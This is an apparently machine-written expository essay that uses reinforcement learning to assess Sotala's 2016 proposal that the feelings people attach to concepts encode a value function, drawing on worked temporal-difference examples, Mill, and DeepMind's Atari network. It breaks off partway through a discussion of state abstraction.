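# Affect as the brain's encoding of a value function: a reinforcement learning account of human values

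## Reward, value functions and affect: what the claim says and how to test it

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an animal or a computer program can learn to act well by trial and error, guided only by a signal that marks some moments as good and others as bad. Its central tool is the value function, an estimate of how much good or bad lies ahead of a given situation. Psychologists use the word affect for feeling considered as pleasant or unpleasant. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposes that the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with thinking of a thing is the form in which the brain keeps its value function, or part of it. This claim, called the identification thesis here, was part of a definition of human values that a future AI system could learn and act on.

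If the thesis is right, a person's feelings about honesty, nuclear power or a dark street are rough summaries of expected reward, and we can learn what the person values by studying those feelings. Testing the thesis requires using the words "reward", "value" and "feeling" carefully, because their meanings overlap in ordinary speech.

### How a learner comes to value situations

At each moment the learner is in some situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single positive or negative number. When an animal eats, the reward is the signal its own nervous system produces, not the food. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describes the agent as a system that computes its rewards internally by comparing its state with its goal. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the learner's task is to find a policy that maximizes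 total reward over time.

Most treatments give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size and a reward two steps away for 81%. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives several reasons for discounting: the future is uncertain, humans and animals appear to prefer immediate reward, money received earlier earns interest, and the mathematics becomes easier.

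The value of a situation *s* is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect from there onward:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward in the situation itself and r₁ the reward one step later, while E stands for an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The average depends on the policy, since a street with a dangerous dog has one value for a walker who crosses over in time and another for a walker who never does. Everything after the first term is just the discounted value of whatever situation comes next, written s′. That gives a shorter equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

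V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Value and reward can have opposite signs. An hour in the dentist's chair brings negative reward but may have positive value, because months without toothache follow. Teachers of reinforcement learning often compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more far-sighted judgement of how good one's position is. The identification thesis is easy to misread because it identifies at least one kind of feeling with value, not reward.

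A learner that starts out ignorant of the values can find them by correcting its guesses. The neuroscientists Kishida and Sands (2021), in *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value of Conscious Experience*, write the correction in two steps. The prediction error, δ (delta), is what the learner has just received plus what it now expects, minus what it had expected before:

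δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The learner then moves the old value by a fraction of that error. The fraction, α (alpha), is the learning rate:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

This is temporal-difference learning. For example, a walker leaves by the front door, goes to the corner and turns into a street where an aggressive dog attacks. The street has a reward of −10, the front door and the corner have none, and the walk ends in the street. All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. The walker updates each place's value on leaving it, using the next place's current value.

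| | Front door | Corner | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After trip 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| After trip 2 | 0 | −2.25 | −7.5 |
| After trip 3 | −1.01 | −4.5 | −8.75 |

On the first trip, the walker learns nothing at the front door or the corner because every value ahead is still 0. On the street, the prediction error is −10, and half of it becomes the street's new value, −5. On the second trip, the error at the corner is 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, so the corner's value drops to −2.25. On the third trip, the error at the front door is 0.9 × (−2.25) ≈ −2.03, so its value drops to about −1.01. Negative value spreads back one place per trip, from the dog to the places that lead to it, although nothing bad has ever happened at the corner or the front door. After many trips, the street settles at −10, the corner at −9 and the front door at −8.1. The Bellman equation then holds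 everywhere and the errors are zero.

This walker stores three numbers and looks them up, which is model-free valuation. The numbers don't record that the corner leads to the street. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts temporal-difference learning, which never estimates how likely one situation is to follow another, with model-based evaluation, which estimates those probabilities and uses them to solve the Bellman equation. A walker who had a model of the route could work out −10, −9 and −8.1 after meeting the dog once, and could reset all three to 0 on hearing that the dog had moved away.

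Animals seem to use both methods. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then removed the lever and made some of the rats ill after they had eaten pellets. When the lever was returned, now disconnected, those rats pressed it less from the start, though they had never fallen ill after a press. They had apparently combined their knowledge that pressing produced pellets with their knowledge that pellets were followed by illness. Adams later found that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses also pressed less after such illness, while rats trained with 500 kept pressing, apparently out of habit.

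There is also physiological evidence that brains compute prediction errors. Kishida and Sands review recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which behave like δ. Before training, the cells fire more when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a flash of light reliably precedes the juice, they respond to the light instead, and they stop firing if the juice doesn't come. The fit is looser in humans, whose dopamine release in an investment game also depended on what they would have won or lost with a different bet. Still, a brain that computes prediction errors needs value estimates, and it remains to be shown where it keeps them and whether a person can feel them.

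### Mood, reaction and the feeling a thought evokes

The review article *The Arithmetic of Emotion* defines affect as a quality of goodness or badness experienced as a feeling state, consciously or not. This quality is usually called valence. Psychologists often add a second dimension, arousal, which runs from calm to activated, but the thesis concerns only valence.

Colombetti (2005), in *Appraising Valence*, finds more than half a dozen uses of the word "valence". It entered English-language psychology in the 1930s as a translation of Kurt Lewin's *Aufforderungscharakter*, the power of an object to invite or repel. Later writers also applied it to behaviour, meaning approach or withdrawal, and to how an experience feels. Colombetti warns that theorists conflate these senses without noticing. This confusion would undermine the identification thesis by making it circular, because a researcher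 who measures valence by whether people approach a thing cannot then use valence to explain why they approach it. The thesis needs valence to mean felt pleasantness or unpleasantness, and it needs a measure of that feeling that is independent of the choice being explained.

Felt valence comes in several forms. A walker who feels low about nothing in particular is in a mood, which *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* describes as prolonged and diffuse, whereas an emotion is shorter and has an object. If a dog then attacks, the walker feels a jolt of fear, which is a feeling caused by an outcome. That evening, somebody mentions the street where it happened, and the thought alone makes the walker uneasy. This last form is concept affect, and the identification thesis is a claim about concept affect only.

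Such feelings are fairly common. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* lists thoughts and memories among the triggers of affect. *Conscious experience and emotion*, which presents an attention-based theory of consciousness, goes further, claiming that every object or event, even one a person only imagines, remembers or anticipates, enters consciousness with an affective interpretation already attached. The thesis needs only the weaker claim that people can have feelings about a particular thing in its absence, because choosing between options means evaluating situations one is not yet in. The jolt of fear comes too late for this evaluation and better matches reward or prediction error. The Monday mood is not about any particular thing, so it is not an evaluation of this kind.

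Someone who fills in a questionnaire about a street on a grey Monday may partly report their mood that day. An experiment has to separate this mood from concept affect, the feeling attached to the street itself. A correlation between ratings and choices is weak evidence about concept affect if a passing mood could have influenced both.

### Correlation, readout or store

The weakest form of the claim is that affect correlates with value. People mostly feel good about things that have gone well for them and bad about things that have hurt them. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it could be true even if affect didn't encode value, for instance if familiarity raised both the feeling and the brain's estimate of value.

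A stronger claim is that affect is a readout of value. The brain would store or compute value elsewhere, and the feeling would reflect the result without driving choice, much as a fuel gauge shows the level in the tank but doesn't power the engine. An even stronger claim is that affect is itself the stored value that the brain uses to make choices.

Suppose someone could change how the walker feels about the street and leave the rest of the walker's brain alone. If the feeling is the stored value, the walker will change route. If the feeling only displays or accompanies a value stored elsewhere, the walker will keep to the same route. However, people sometimes consult their feelings on purpose, as when someone imagines accepting a job and notices a sinking sensation. A feeling that only displays a value can influence a decision in this way, so evidence that feelings sway deliberate decisions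 fits that account quite well. The strongest claim, that the feeling is the stored value, requires feelings to affect choices even when people don't consult them.

Sotala writes that the value function might be "at least partially encoded" in the affect of concepts. This is the strongest version of the claim, hedged because the neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that "liking" a thing and "wanting" it can occur separately, so feeling may carry only one ingredient of value. Kishida and Sands are less committal about mechanism. They hypothesise that the brain's representations of changing situations come with representations of affective valence, which they equate with subjective value. This would be true whether affect is a store of value or a readout of it.

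### Six requirements for an encoding of value

The definitions also imply that anything that encodes a value function must predict future reward, change with the organism's condition, spread from an outcome to the situations that lead to it, help cause choices, put different goods on one scale, and extend to new situations.

Value concerns future reward, unlike the other things a feeling might track. Over the walker's three trips, the prediction error on the street shrinks from −10 to −5 to −2.5, while the street's value falls from −5 to −7.5 to −8.75. A feeling that tracks prediction error should therefore fade with repetition, while one that tracks value should deepen. A feeling that tracks reward should stay the same from trip to trip and be absent at the corner, where nothing happens.

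A meal is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, so the feeling has to shift with the organism's condition. Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013), in *Levels of Valence*, give the example of cool water, which is unpleasant to someone who is cold and refreshing to someone who is hot. The speed of the shift can also help show what kind of learning is involved. A learner that relies only on stored values must experience cool water again in its new condition before its value for the water changes, unless it has already stored separate values for when it is hot and when it is cold. A model-based learner can revise the value before experiencing the water again.

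Affect must also spread to whatever leads to the outcome, rather than to everything associated with it. Simple association would make a walker dread the quiet park beyond the street as readily as the corner before it. Temporal-difference learning predicts that the walker will come to dread the corner, because it leads to the dog, but will not dread the park once past the dog. Sotala mentions a person who, after an assault on a particular street, comes to fear the thought of walking there again. That fits the thesis, but simple association would produce the same fear. Unease about the corner but not the park would be better evidence.

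The requirement that affect help cause choice is the most important, because a faithful readout of value that had no effect on choice could meet the other five. Only cases in which an experiment or injury alters the feeling can settle whether affect meets it. Such cases need careful interpretation, because in actor–critic designs for reinforcement learning, a value function (the critic) trains a separate policy (the actor), which then selects actions without consulting any values. If brains worked like that, a person who lost all affect might keep old habits for years and fail only at forming new ones. Intact habits in such a person would be evidence against affect being the value used at the moment of choice, but affect could still have been the value function that trained those habits.

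Choosing between calling one's mother and doing the laundry, an example from Shuman and colleagues, requires a common measure for the two. A value function provides one by returning a single number, but a person can feel good and bad about the same thing at once. Shuman and colleagues distinguish five kinds of valence: pleasantness, helpfulness to one's goals, power, fit with one's self-image, and moral goodness. These can conflict. Reading Facebook at work is pleasant but gets in the way of a goal, while proofreading an article is unpleasant but helps with one. Shuman and colleagues suggest that these separate "micro-valences" combine into one "macro-valence", which then informs choice. This is a proposal for research, not yet a finding. It also matters where the valences combine, because if this happens outside feeling, then feelings are inputs to the value function and something else stores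 it.

Finally, a table that lists values for three places gives no value for a fourth. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and ordinary life has more, so a learner must estimate the value of situations it has never met from what they share with familiar ones. Treating different situations as the same for the purpose of learning or choosing is called state abstraction, and concepts are an obvious candidate for how people do it. Someone with the concept of a street with a loose dog can feel uneasy about such a street in a city they have never visited. People have to generalize selectively, since a walker who came to dread all streets would be estimating the future badly. But a value estimate can be inaccurate, so a phobia does not refute the thesis, provided that the fear grew out of past reward in the way a value would and steers the person's choices as a value would.

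## Sotala's 2016 proposal: values as concepts that carry affect

Sotala, then a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, presented the definition at a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. Sotala calls the future AI systems that would use this definition value learners. Daniel Dewey had proposed in 2011 that such a system keep a pool of possible utility functions, which are rules that score outcomes by how good they are. The system would take the action with the highest average score, weighting each function by its probability. Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, objected that neither people nor the machine would have a criterion for judging whether any function in the pool is correct. Finding one requires a clearer idea of what a human value is.

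### What preferences leave out

Economists already have a candidate for a definition of values, the preference. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, a person prefers option A to option B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent, and a utility function represents a consistent set of such preferences as numbers. A preference in this sense is a function that takes in the state of the person and the world and returns a choice. Economists can use it to predict behaviour without considering the mental process that produces the choice. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people's preferences are often inconsistent, but Sotala thinks that ignoring the mental process is a bigger problem.

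One problem with inferring values from choices is that a person's desires can conflict. A drug addict can want a drug and also want not to want it, and a record of choices shows only which desire the addict acted on. In a test for young children called Less Is More, a child points to a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and receives the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats even though they understand the rule. Taken literally, their choices reveal a preference for fewer treats. Sotala presumes that the children weren't happy to get fewer, although the researchers did not report their reactions.

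Choices also don't show how a person experiences an outcome. Someone can pursue something compulsively without enjoying it. Sotala thinks that behaviour people both want and like should count for more than behaviour they only want, and presents this judgement as an intuition.

The other two complaints are that a bare preference doesn't explain how preferences change or how they extend to new cases. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the air above their land, to any height. After aircraft were invented, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Justice Douglas wrote that the old rule would expose every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits. Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed right because it took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. To see that, one has to know why people wanted control of their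 land. A list of their past choices about land would not help, because none involved aircraft.

The aircraft case is a good argument against treating preferences as just a list, but it doesn't show that the missing structure has anything to do with feeling. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes the same difficulty as the value generalization problem. People care about far more than their actions can demonstrate, so an AI must predict most of their values from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx proposes that values have a rational structure in which some generate others, so an AI can infer a person's unseen values from the ones it knows. The AI would need to know people's reasons, but not necessarily their feelings, so Sotala needs a separate argument for the role of reward and affect.

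### How evolution could select rewards

That argument starts from the fact that humans learn many behaviours that evolution could not have programmed in advance. Evolution favours traits that raise fitness, roughly the number of surviving descendants that an animal and its relatives leave. An animal cannot observe its lifetime fitness, so it cannot learn by trying to increase fitness directly. It has to learn from rewards it can observe, and some of these lead to more descendants than others.

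Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. They take a particular learner and a range of environments it might be born into. Each candidate reward function *r* leads the learner to live differently, producing a life history *h*, and a fitness function *F* scores that history. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score:

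r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

The average, E, covers both the environments and the chance events within a life. In simulations, the best reward did not resemble fitness, and the formula doesn't require it to.

In one simulation, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid could eat in one corner and drink in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, so quenching thirst raised the agent's reward even before it ate. All the functions that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalized thirst in this way. The size of the penalty mattered, because agents that gained too much reward from drinking ate too rarely.

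In another simulation, food appeared only in closed boxes, and only in the second half of an agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than simply being hungry. Agents with this function opened boxes even before there was any food, so they could feed themselves as soon as it appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then. Sotala uses this result to explain why humans and many other animals enjoy play and exploration that bring no other reward.

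In these simulations, the reward function and the value function hold different information. Water is useful in every environment, so selection can build a dislike of thirst into the reward function. The water's location changes from one life to the next, so each agent has to learn it and store it in its value function. This suggests that people largely share the same rewards, while their values depend on their individual histories.

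Sotala infers that evolution should have given organisms rewards close to the optimal ones. The simulations support this only indirectly, since Singh and colleagues found the best reward functions by trying thousands of candidates, not by letting agents reproduce. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), rewards did evolve through reproduction. Evolution stopped when food was too plentiful, and the rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. Sotala's inference is thus safest for things that made a large difference to survival.

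Sotala adds emotions to the obvious sources of reward, such as food and pain. According to appraisal theories, an emotion results from a person's evaluation of an event. Sadness, for example, follows from the judgement that something is lost for good. Events that don't physically resemble each other can lead to the same judgement, including events that no human has ever experienced. The psychologists Ira Roseman and Craig Smith imagine a future in which people can clone themselves, and a man who wants to do so but believes he has lost the chance will feel sad, as he would at losing a first love. An appraisal therefore groups situations by a feature that mattered in evolution, which is a form of state abstraction.

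Sotala proposes that the emotions then act as rewards, positive when they reflect desirable states and negative when they reflect undesirable ones. This would give a learner much more frequent feedback. Robert Marinier and John Laird (2008) built a simulated agent with simple appraisals and found that it learned faster than a standard agent, which received reward only when it reached its goal.

### The two parts of the definition

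To use its rewards well, a learner has to recognize which situations are alike. Suppose eating is rewarding, and a kitchen, a canteen, a market stall and a friend's dinner table are each one action away from eating. Sotala expects an organism to form a common concept for these four situations, and to place it closer to the concept of eating than to the concept of a situation many actions away from eating. As support, Sotala cites an Atari-playing network that developed similar internal representations for game positions of similar value.

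The first part of the definition follows from this. Sotala suggests that human values are "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards", and that those past rewards make both the concepts and the situations they cover "valued for their own sake". The second part, the identification thesis, is "a further suggestion" that the value function "might be at least partially encoded" in the affect of those concepts.

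Either part could be true without the other. People might group situations by reward but store the resulting values in a form they can't feel, or affect might encode the value of concepts that people had formed for other reasons, such as visual similarity. The paper's abstract merges the two parts and omits the "might", stating that values encode the value function by carrying affect. The body of the paper more accurately reflects what Sotala had evidence for.

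The definition is also very broad. A value function assigns a number to every situation, so lunch and the bus stop count as values along with honesty and freedom. Sotala accepts this and writes that any concept a person has, conscious or not, can be a value. This breadth makes the definition useful for predicting choices, but it also means the definition can't distinguish what people care about deeply from what they find mildly convenient.

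A harder problem is that affect plays two roles. The pleasantness or unpleasantness of an emotion is a source of reward, while the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept is a stored estimate of future reward. Sotala treats moral intuitions as both, first explaining them as the affect that concepts such as incest already carry and later listing them among the sources of reward. If a feeling counts as reward whenever it occurs, merely thinking of a well-loved concept would raise that concept's value further. A learning rule could prevent this, for example by counting only feelings about events that actually happen, but Sotala doesn't provide one.

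### Sotala's evaluation and the comparison with Sezener

An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the paper lacked an evaluation, so Sotala added one with eight criteria. Sotala also applied them to the closest earlier proposal, Can Eren Sezener's *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (2015), which offers a general framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour. The framework models the person as an agent that acts to maximize a sum of rewards, and searches for the program that generates those rewards. Very many programs would fit any record of behaviour, so Sezener uses a rule from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff that treats shorter programs as more probable in advance. The resulting program is the person's reward function, which the framework equates with the person's values.

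The table gives Sotala's verdicts on both proposals.

| Criterion | Sotala | Sezener |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologically realistic | Based on psychology, but leaves out unemotional moral reasoning | Realistic models are among the many it allows |
| Allows for individual variation | Yes | Yes |
| Testable | No novel predictions yet | Too general for novel predictions |
| Fits existing theories | Moderately | Possible, but not yet attempted |
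| Covers every kind of value | Yes, any concept can be a value | In principle, but the search may favour the wrong programs |
| Handles inner conflict | Partly | Apparently not |
| Handles changing values | Yes | In principle |
| Extends to new cases | Yes, by simulating how rewarding a person would find them | Only if the inferred function happens to generalize as a person would |

Sotala's most serious admission is that the framework is "currently insufficiently specific to make novel predictions", and the paper leaves them to later work. The framework can explain the evidence in the paper but didn't predict it, so that evidence supports it less strongly than successful predictions would. The framework lacks novel predictions partly because Sotala doesn't commit to a learning rule. Adding temporal-difference learning to the thesis does yield predictions, but one of them is a problem for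 the first part of the definition.

Sotala's account only partly handles inner conflict, which was the first complaint against preference. An addict's wish to quit can appear as negative affect around the concept of being a drug user, but this does not explain why the addict takes the drug anyway. Sotala suggests adding separate mental modules for short-term and long-term reward, which would give a person more than one value function. Sotala also notes that the brain may contain several reinforcement learning mechanisms, and that the paper doesn't establish which of them the definition describes.

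Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Literature Review*, a 2019 survey of theories of human values by AI safety researchers, object that Sezener's proposal relies on behaviour alone, which would include unconscious or "parasitic" behaviour. They add that no computer could carry out the calculation exactly. Sotala had already noted this second problem in a 2015 blog post under the username xuenay, but said that computable approximations might be possible.

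The two proposals differ most in which part of the learner they identify with a person's values. Suppose someone came to care about honesty because it won approval. If values are the reward function, this person values approval, and honesty is a means of getting it. A machine that could supply the approval some other way would have no reason to preserve the honesty. If values are concepts that have been associated with reward, honesty is itself one of the person's values. The second description is probably closer to how most people think of their own values, but it is correct only if honesty becomes more than a means to approval.

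### Mill on money and virtue

John Stuart Mill described such a change in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He holds that people ultimately desire only happiness, by which he means pleasure and the absence of pain, so he has to explain why some people plainly desire money and virtue for themselves. Money, he writes, is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and its worth lies in what it can buy. But because people associate it with everything it buys, they come to want it for itself. The desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing as the other desires fade. Virtue can change in the same way. People first want it as a means to pleasure and protection from pain, and can come to love it "without looking to any end beyond it".

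This is close to the first part of Sotala's definition, with association in place of reinforcement learning. Mill also comes close to the second part when he claims that thinking of an object as desirable and thinking of it as pleasant are the same thing, except when one desires it for its consequences. He differs from Sotala in making this exception. A value function consists of expected consequences, so the identification thesis must also apply to the affect of mere means, such as the walker's street corner. For Mill, the pleasantness of the thought marks what a person desires as an end.

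Mill says that money has become a part of the miser's happiness, to reconcile the desire for money with his claim that people desire only happiness. G. E. Moore ridiculed this in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore objects that happiness for Mill is a feeling, and coins are not part of anyone's feelings. He says Mill has in effect "broken down the distinction between means and ends" on which his own theory depends. Mill's defenders can answer that the pleasure of having the coins is the relevant part of happiness, since Mill writes that mere possession makes the miser happy, or that the miser thinks it would. In reinforcement learning terms, however, that answer makes possession a reward. Moore's complaint then applies to Sotala as well, because a value function estimates reward that comes from something else, and a thing that is good only because it predicts reward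 is a means.

### Can a learned value last?

Suppose that a child receives praise worth +10 each time the child shares a toy, and that nothing else good or bad follows. The value of sharing settles at 10. Then the praise stops for good. On the next occasion the child receives 0 where 10 was expected, so the prediction error is −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value drops to 9. Each further unrewarded trial removes another tenth of what is left:

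V after n trials = 10 × 0.9ⁿ

After 10 trials the value is about 3.5, and after 20 it is about 1.2, or 12% of the original. After 44 trials, less than 1% remains. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, the value never becomes permanent.

Sotala distinguishes "intrinsic" values, which people keep even after the original source of reward is gone, from instrumental values, which lose their appeal once that source is gone. Reward can become attached to a concept in either way, and Sotala gives no rule for predicting which. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Sotala's work, contains the same tension. It says that people come to inherently value states that lead to reward, but also that their preferences correspond to expected reward. A preference that corresponds to expected reward should disappear when the expectation does.

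Singh, Lewis and colleagues, whose work on optimal reward Sotala uses, had already asked what it could mean for a reinforcement learner to do something "for its own sake" in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). One old answer is that such activities have become secondary rewards, which are rewarding because they predict primary rewards such as food. They reject this answer because a secondary reward loses its power unless it is often paired again with the primary one, whereas animals keep exploring without this pairing. Rats will even cross an electrified grid to reach a new space. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration a primary reward. Sotala's definition places the things that people value for their own sake in learned value functions, which Singh and colleagues treat as the basis of secondary reward.

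Mill's crisis in the autumn of 1826 looks more like a general depression than the fading of one learned value. Aged 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the social reforms he worked for came about at once, and realized that he would not. In his *Autobiography* (1873), he attributes this to his education, which had used praise and blame to attach pleasure to the general good. He thought these ties were artificial and that his habit of analysis had dissolved them. But he had also lost his pleasure in books and music, along with his vanity and ambition. His feelings began to return within about six months, when a passage in a memoir moved him to tears, though no new round of praise had retrained them. His story does show that someone can keep working for an end that no longer attracts him, since he went on writing and giving speeches "by the mere force of habit".

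Sotala could answer the fading objection by pointing out that values change only with experience. A person who never returns to a street after an assault there can't learn from walking it safely, so the fear can last for decades. This answer works well for aversions but badly for things people seek out, because a person who keeps sharing or telling the truth will do so many times without reward.

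In those cases, a better answer is that the reward seldom stops entirely. If one act of sharing in five still brings praise worth 10, the value of sharing stays around 2 instead of falling to 0. Sharing may also bring friendship and a good reputation, and Sotala's framework allows several sources of reward to contribute to the value of one concept. Losing one source would then leave the value largely intact. This probably explains much of why human values seem permanent, but it makes them well-supported means to reward rather than ends in themselves.

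Habit could account for some of the rest. Mill writes that people can keep doing things from habit that they no longer desire, and that a person of confirmed virtue persists even when the pleasure has much diminished. An actor–critic learner could also persist for a while, since its policy is separate from the value estimates that trained it. If so, the fact that someone keeps acting on a value would be poor evidence that they still hold it.

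Sotala could also claim that some learned values themselves become rewards. Evolution can hardly specify honesty or social standing in a newborn's brain, but it might have produced a mechanism that makes whatever reliably brought reward in childhood rewarding in itself. The formal definition in Singh and colleagues allows this, because it lets reward depend on the learner's entire history, although their experiments tried only much simpler functions. The affect of a person's deepest values would then reflect reward as well as expected reward, so the identification thesis would be only partly true of those values. The mechanism would also need limits, or an animal could go on pressing a lever with undiminished pleasure long after the food had run out.

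The most modest answer is to reinterpret the phrase. A stored value, like the walker's number for the corner, does not include the reasons for it. Someone who consults such a value finds that sharing feels good and need not think of any further benefit, so people can value a thing for its own sake even though its value came from elsewhere and will fade. This reading keeps the thesis intact but gives up Sotala's claim that intrinsic values outlive their source. Unlike Sotala's version, it also predicts that once every source of reward has gone, the good feeling about sharing should weaken with each further act. If the value had turned into a reward, sharing would keep feeling as good as it did at first.

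## An Atari-playing network and the claim that concepts form around reward

Sotala's main evidence that concepts form around reward is a neural network that learned to play Atari games. The network grouped some game positions by value, but its design made this likely.

### Why a learner has to group situations

Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations a learner can meet. Three features give 8 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* explains that this growth makes learning slow if the learner must find the best action for each combination separately. A learner that ignores irrelevant features can apply one experience to many situations.

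The learner still needs a way to tell which features are irrelevant. Sotala proposes that it uses reward, so a kitchen and a market stall should share a concept because each is one action away from eating. Sotala uses "concept" loosely to mean a point or region in a mental space where similar things lie close together. By that definition, a cluster of similar internal states in a neural network is a simple concept, so a network can provide evidence about how concepts form.

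### What DeepMind's network learned

In 2015, the AI company DeepMind presented the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned 49 Atari games using the same design for each. It received only the pixels on the screen and the game score, and reached roughly human level on 29 of the games. For every possible move, the network estimated an action value, Q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward to expect from making move *a* in situation *s* and playing as well as possible afterwards. It usually made the move with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. DeepMind trained it to reduce a prediction error much like the walker's:

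δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here "max" means the value of the best move in the next situation.

The network's last hidden layer, the one just before the output, has 512 units, so it turns each screen into a list of 512 numbers. DeepMind recorded these lists while the trained network played Space Invaders for two hours. The researchers then used an algorithm called t-SNE to plot each list as a point on a flat map. t-SNE is designed to keep similar lists close together, but long distances on the map mean little. The researchers coloured each point by the value the network predicted for that screen.

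Screens that looked alike tended to lie close together on the map, as did some screens that looked different but had similar values. Near the end of a level, for instance, the player's protective bunkers no longer matter much, and screens that differed in their bunkers lay close together. A second map added positions from 30 minutes of human play. These overlapped with the machine's positions, so the grouping also covered positions that the network's own strategy had not produced. Sotala adds that similar-looking screens with different values lay apart, and concludes that the network had learned "a primitive concept space".

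### Why grouping by value was close to built in

The network calculates each action value as a weighted sum of the 512 numbers:

Q(s, a) = wₐ · h(s) + bₐ

Here h(s) is the list of numbers for the screen, wₐ is the list of weights for move *a*, and bₐ is a constant. If two screens have nearly the same list, they must have nearly the same action values. So two screens with very different values can't have the same list, however similar they look. Any network of this design that predicts values accurately has to separate them, so the separation is not evidence about how minds form concepts.

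Two screens could have identical action values but very different lists, because Space Invaders has six moves and so only six weighted sums constrain the 512 numbers. The network put screens with similar values but different bunkers close together, which is therefore a real finding, though not a surprising one. DeepMind trained the network only to predict action values, so training did little to preserve differences that don't affect the score. A network trained to predict the next image would have had to encode the bunkers.

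Kaj Sotala had made the same argument in an earlier blog post, and one reader doubted that the network had concepts such as ship, shield or bullet. The reader expected human players to adapt quickly if the ship fired down from the top of the screen, and asked whether the network could generalize at all. Changing the game in this way is a better test for concepts than closeness on a map, because people can use their concepts outside the task in which they learned them.

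### What each kind of grouping loses

Computer scientists have worked out what a learner can safely ignore under different rules for grouping situations. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman distinguish five such rules, including the last three in this table. The first row is closest to Sotala's wording.

| Rule: pool situations that have… | What the learner keeps | What it can lose |
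|---|---|---|
| the same overall value | How good the situation is | Which action to take |
| the same value for every action | The best policy for the present rewards | Where actions lead and why they pay |
| the same best action | What to do now | How good the situation is, and sometimes the ability to learn the best policy |
| the same rewards and the same next groups for every action | Everything needed to predict reward | Only details that never affect reward |

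The kitchen and the market stall show the weakness of the first rule. Opening the fridge leads to eating in the kitchen, while paying the seller does at the stall. A learner that stored only the value the two places share would have no basis for choosing an action in either.

Pooling by the value of every action avoids this problem and works well while the rewards stay the same. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) proves that if the action values of pooled situations never differ by more than ε (epsilon), the values calculated for the groups are wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 1. The limit holds even if the pooled situations lead to different places.

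Grouping situations by best action alone is riskier, because it mixes situations of unequal value and so distorts the estimates the learner uses to choose actions. In an example from Walsh and colleagues of an agent moving around a grid, grouping by best action alone kept only the agent's horizontal position, and planning with that produced a worse policy. Grouping by best action and its value kept both coordinates and led to the best policy.

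The last rule in the table is bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it as grouping states only when every action brings the same immediate reward and the same chances of reaching each next group. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes it as one of the strictest forms of abstraction. It usually leaves the learner with more groups, but these can remain useful when the rewards change.

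Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with a 3 × 3 grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for stepping from the middle column into the right-hand one. Moving right is always best, so the agent can treat all nine squares as one situation and still act perfectly. But it can't predict its rewards, because moving right is rewarded from only three of the nine squares and so seems to earn 1/3 on average. Grouping the squares by column gives three situations and predicts every reward. If the reward then moves to another column, the best direction depends on where the agent is. An agent that grouped the squares by column can keep that grouping and just learn a new policy, but one that merged all the squares can't represent the solution.

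Bodily needs change the rewards in a similar way. Suppose an animal is hungry and thirsty, and that eating and drinking are each worth 10. For simplicity, this example counts only the reward from the next thing the animal consumes. Food and water have the same value and require the same action, so the animal pools them as "something to consume", with a stored value of 10. At first, it loses no reward by doing this.

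Then the animal drinks until it is no longer thirsty. Water is now worth 0 and food is still worth 10, but the animal can't use the pooled concept to choose between them. If it chooses at random, it gets 5 on average instead of 10. If it goes to the water, the prediction error is −10, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the concept's value falls to 5, so the animal also values food less.

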